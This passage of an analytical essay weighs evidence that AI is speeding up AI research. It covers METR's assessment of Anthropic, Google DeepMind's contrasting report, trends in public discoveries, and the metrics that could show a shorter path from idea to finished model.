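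The forecast moved this far because of one estimate, so it could move back just as easily. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If it were 1.3 times, much of the reason for changing the forecast would disappear.

Earlier forecasts were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and expert forecasters an 8% chance, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

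According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that an explosion was unlikely to improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several factors of ten. Erdil and Barnett's limit is compatible with the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, because AI could take over research in 2027 and then run into diminishing returns almost immediately.

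Even an explosion that ended that early could bring a sudden gain. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up, AI researchers would find a tenfold improvement in under six weeks, instead of ten months at the recent pace. If the company could put that improvement into a model without a long training run, the model's capabilities would jump before progress slowed again.

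## Checking the estimate against what companies report

The estimate for a new architecture is 5.6 to 9.4 months from idea to model. The most direct test of it would use a company's records of when someone first tested each idea and when that idea went into a final training run. The evidence that companies and outside evaluators published in 2026 is mostly about how fast finished models improve. This is a less direct test, but shorter delays and faster research should both speed up that improvement.

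### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

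The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

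When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved still judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Their judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

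METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica. It is much less certain of its guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that guess would mean AI added 0.8 times the old pace and everything else added 0.2 times. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

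METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Experiment compute could still matter, because a company can keep accelerating for some time before scarce chips hold it back. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. But that evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

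Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will be leading the company's research on its own by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the extrapolation is right, people were still leading the research when the doubling happened.

### Anthropic's own estimate

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

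"Not yet twofold" and "roughly twofold" can therefore describe almost the same number. The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In its review of the risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its November share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

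Anthropic had reasons to want a favourable review, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But it isn't obvious which answer would have suited the company best, since faster progress could attract investors but also bring more regulation.

### Could shorter delays explain the doubling?

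Shortening the time from idea to model can speed up progress for a while, even if researchers don't come up with ideas any faster. Suppose that time fell from 13 months to between 5.6 and 9.4 months over the past year. The year's models would then have incorporated 15.6 to 19.4 months of ideas instead of the usual 12, so methods would have improved 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as usual.

If methods normally contribute two-thirds of progress and training compute contributes the rest, overall progress would have been 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. That is well below METR's figure of 1.9, but it could account for all of the 1.4 that METR got when it included every developer's models. The calculation also overstates how much this explanation can account for, because it treats every idea as if it were a new architecture, and changes that need less testing had less delay to remove.

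The next year should help to distinguish between the explanations, because a burst of progress caused by shorter delays would be temporary. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old pace through 2027 without faster growth in compute, the company must be producing more or better insights.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Training compute grows at its usual rate and supplies part of the progress, so methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods.

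The answer depends on how much of the earlier progress came from methods:

| Share of earlier progress due to methods | Speed-up needed in methods | Speed-up needed in labour |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3× | 9× |
| Two-thirds | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 80% | 2.3× | 5.1× |

Cotra puts the labour speed-up at 4 to 9 times, allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration AI caused. The speed-up would have to be higher by now, perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In Cotra's usage, a speed-up of 10 times means that each researcher would do everything ten times as fast.

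Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. This agrees with the estimate, but staff may have meant a different kind of speed-up, which makes the agreement less reassuring. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as providing little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

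These figures are far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Redwood's of 1.55, although those estimates are for earlier models. Either the newer models help much more, or AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

The same calculation is a weak test of the elasticity between labour and experiment compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour can at most double the rate at which methods improve. A speed-up of 2.3 to 3 times would exceed that limit, unless experiment compute also grew faster than before or researchers got more out of each experiment. But METR's lower figure of 1.4 requires methods to improve only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, which an elasticity of 0.5 allows.

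### What Kaplan adds about training compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic, he said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

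Kaplan's statement supports METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also favours the bottom row of the table, in which AI has to speed up labour by about five times instead of nine. And it weakens one rival explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's strong results. Todd had suggested that Mythos might be about five times as large as its predecessor, because it cost about five times as much to use. Such a model would bring some future progress forward without speeding up later progress. But if outsiders have been overestimating training compute, price is a poor guide to it. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, though, not all of them, and Mythos may be an exception.

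Smaller training runs also reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments. A test at 1% of the scale of a 10^26-operation run takes 10^24 operations. If the company keeps its largest run at 10^26 operations while its stock of research chips doubles, it can run twice as many such tests. That would ease the shortage of near-frontier experiments that worried Whitfill and Wu, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that companies need it mainly for experiments.

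### Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated research end to end.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more compute and greater investment in the organisation.

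The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take another view a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, rather than an AI that redesigns itself.

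Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, the lab needs more effort to keep its old pace. AI could supply most of that extra effort, which would make it a major factor in progress even if the capability index continued along the same straight line. Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with a faster launch schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

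### Why the two companies' results differ

Each company uses its own index, and one set of benchmarks may pick up recent gains that another misses. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Five points near the top of an index might represent more or less improvement than five points near the bottom. If high scores are hard to raise, an index could rise in a straight line while the models improved faster and faster.

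The earlier rate depends on which years an analyst includes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls in that faster period. Comparing Anthropic's progress with the rate in 2022 would probably give a larger speed-up than 1.9, while a baseline that ran well into 2026 would give a smaller one. A different baseline could therefore explain Google DeepMind's result only if that baseline included much of the recent progress.

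The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models show faster progress. An outsider who saw only public scores from both companies might think they had made similar progress.

The News International reports that the share of Google's code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Around 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May. The companies count code in different ways, but Google DeepMind seems to have automated its coding somewhat later than Anthropic.

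Research takes an estimated 5.6 to 9.4 months to reach a finished model, so a new architecture that Google's agents first tested in July would reach one between December and April. A report written in October was too early to show most of the effect. If timing explains the difference, Google DeepMind's index should start to rise faster in the first half of 2027.

The companies' reports may also differ because AI is helping some of them more than others. Anthropic might have better coding agents, or might give them more of the work. Google DeepMind has more ways to improve by spending money, since its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year.

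Timing seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but the gap may also be small. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 for Anthropic. If Google DeepMind's true figure were 1.1, the company could fairly call that no significant acceleration. Both reports would then be accurate, and the companies would differ by less than the uncertainty in either measurement.

### Have public discoveries accelerated?

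If agents are speeding up research in general, some of the effect should appear outside AI companies. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to look for changes in the pace of discovery, treating January 2026 as the likely turning point.

Cunningham and Rush found a sharp acceleration in software security. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but they found this harder to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. They also counted three problems from well-known lists that people solved with AI in 2026, and they call this weak evidence of acceleration.

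The third category, better algorithms, is the closest to the insights that improve AI models, and they found no clear acceleration in it. They tracked seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess engine Stockfish and the speed of a commercial program for solving planning problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Five contributions to the NanoGPT record had been credited to AI, and together they made up a fairly small share of the total improvement.

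This result is evidence against a general speed-up in algorithm research, but it doesn't contradict METR's later assessment. People have spent a lot on using AI to find security flaws, and perhaps much less on using it to improve chess engines. AI companies may also keep their best findings to themselves. Cunningham and Rush note that Anthropic limited how much its public model, Claude Fable 5, would help develop frontier language models, which would slow public contests more than the company's own research.

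The improvements companies have announced are modest. In May 2025 Google DeepMind said that its agent AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI said that work done with GPT-5.6 Sol had made generating text over 15% more efficient. Neither gain comes close to doubling a company's pace, but many gains of this size together could.

In the security records, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the number of flaws found. Agents can likewise produce many more research findings without improving models in proportion, so counting findings can overstate progress.

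### Time from first test to final run

The clearest sign of a shorter path from idea to model would be less time between an idea's first test and its use in a final training run. AI companies have this information in their experiment logs and training recipes. Outsiders could learn it only if a company, or an evaluator with access like METR's, disclosed it.

A simple average of the time from idea to model can fall even if no idea takes less time. Suppose a model released last year included ten large changes that each took 12 months and ten small ones that each took four, for an average of eight months. If this year's model has the same mix plus 30 more small changes made by agents, the average falls to 5.6 months, although large changes still take 12.

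The average also leaves out ideas that are still waiting to go into a model. A better method is to take all the promising ideas a company first tested in a given month and see what share had reached a model after three, six and nine months. The company should do this separately for data filters, architectures and post-training methods, because they reach a model by different routes.

Agents could make the delay look longer, too. Once tests require few resources, an agent might try an idea on a tiny model months before anyone pursues it. Measuring the delay from the first test that led to a larger one would avoid this.

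### Experiment compute per adopted improvement

The second figure to watch is how much experiment compute a company uses for each improvement it adopts. If agents choose experiments better, as Jaffe and Sherburn found on single chips, this figure should fall. Only the companies know it, since their financial documents may reveal total spending on research compute but not how many improvements the spending produced.

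Counting improvements is unreliable because a company can split one change into several. Suppose it uses 12 units of experiment compute to find ten changes that each raise efficiency by 7.2%. Together they double efficiency, at 1.2 units per change. If the company records the same work as 20 changes of 3.5%, the compute per change falls to 0.6 units, even though nothing has improved. Experiment compute per doubling of efficiency is a better measure because it is 12 units either way.

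A full account should include the compute that runs the agents. Otherwise a company could appear to use its chips better when it has only moved them from running experiments to running agents. The figure may also rise even as agents improve, because later ideas are harder to find. To separate the two effects, a company could occasionally give new agents an old research problem and measure how much compute they need to reach the old result, provided the answer wasn't in their training data.

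### Release intervals

Release dates are the easiest sign to follow because anyone can collect them, but they are easy to misread as a measure of research speed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Argon was Google DeepMind's first proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class in over seven months. Google then launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, an average of 12 days apart. Releases became about 18 times as frequent, but research did not speed up that much, since models in one family can share a base model.

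Intervals between new base models would be more useful. Companies know these intervals, but outsiders have to infer them from public statements and similarities between models. Even these intervals don't directly measure the time from an idea to a more capable model, because a company could start a new training run every two months and still take a year to get a new architecture into one.

Safety testing can also hide a shorter time from idea to model. If a company finishes models sooner but tests them for longer before release, the public will see no change in the time between releases.

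### Steps and slopes in capability indices

A steeper slope in a capability index means that models are continuing to improve at a faster rate, whereas a single jump is a one-time gain. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish indices for the models they can test, but companies hold the scores of the unreleased models that come between those.

A one-time step up in scores and a lasting increase in the pace of progress are hard to tell apart at first. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the step was worth about five months of progress. If the slope had instead become 1.9 times as steep, models would have been 6.1 points above the old line after six months, nearly the same gap. After a year they would have been 12.2 points above it, compared with 5.8 after a single step. An analyst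 therefore needs about a year of scores, or scores from several internal models close together in time, to distinguish such a step from a nearly doubled pace.

The choice of comparison can exaggerate how much a new model improved. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Argon 53 points, 23 more than Google's previous model above the Flash class. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best earlier Google model in that comparison, had already scored 41, so Argon's gain over it was 12 points.

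To avoid reading too much into a few points, Epoch AI fits several curves to part of the record and checks which best predicts the scores it left out. Analysts could run the same test on internal models' scores and repeat it with other measures, such as time horizons. If, on several measures, a steeper slope predicts new scores better than a single step does, the acceleration is less likely to come from the choice of index.
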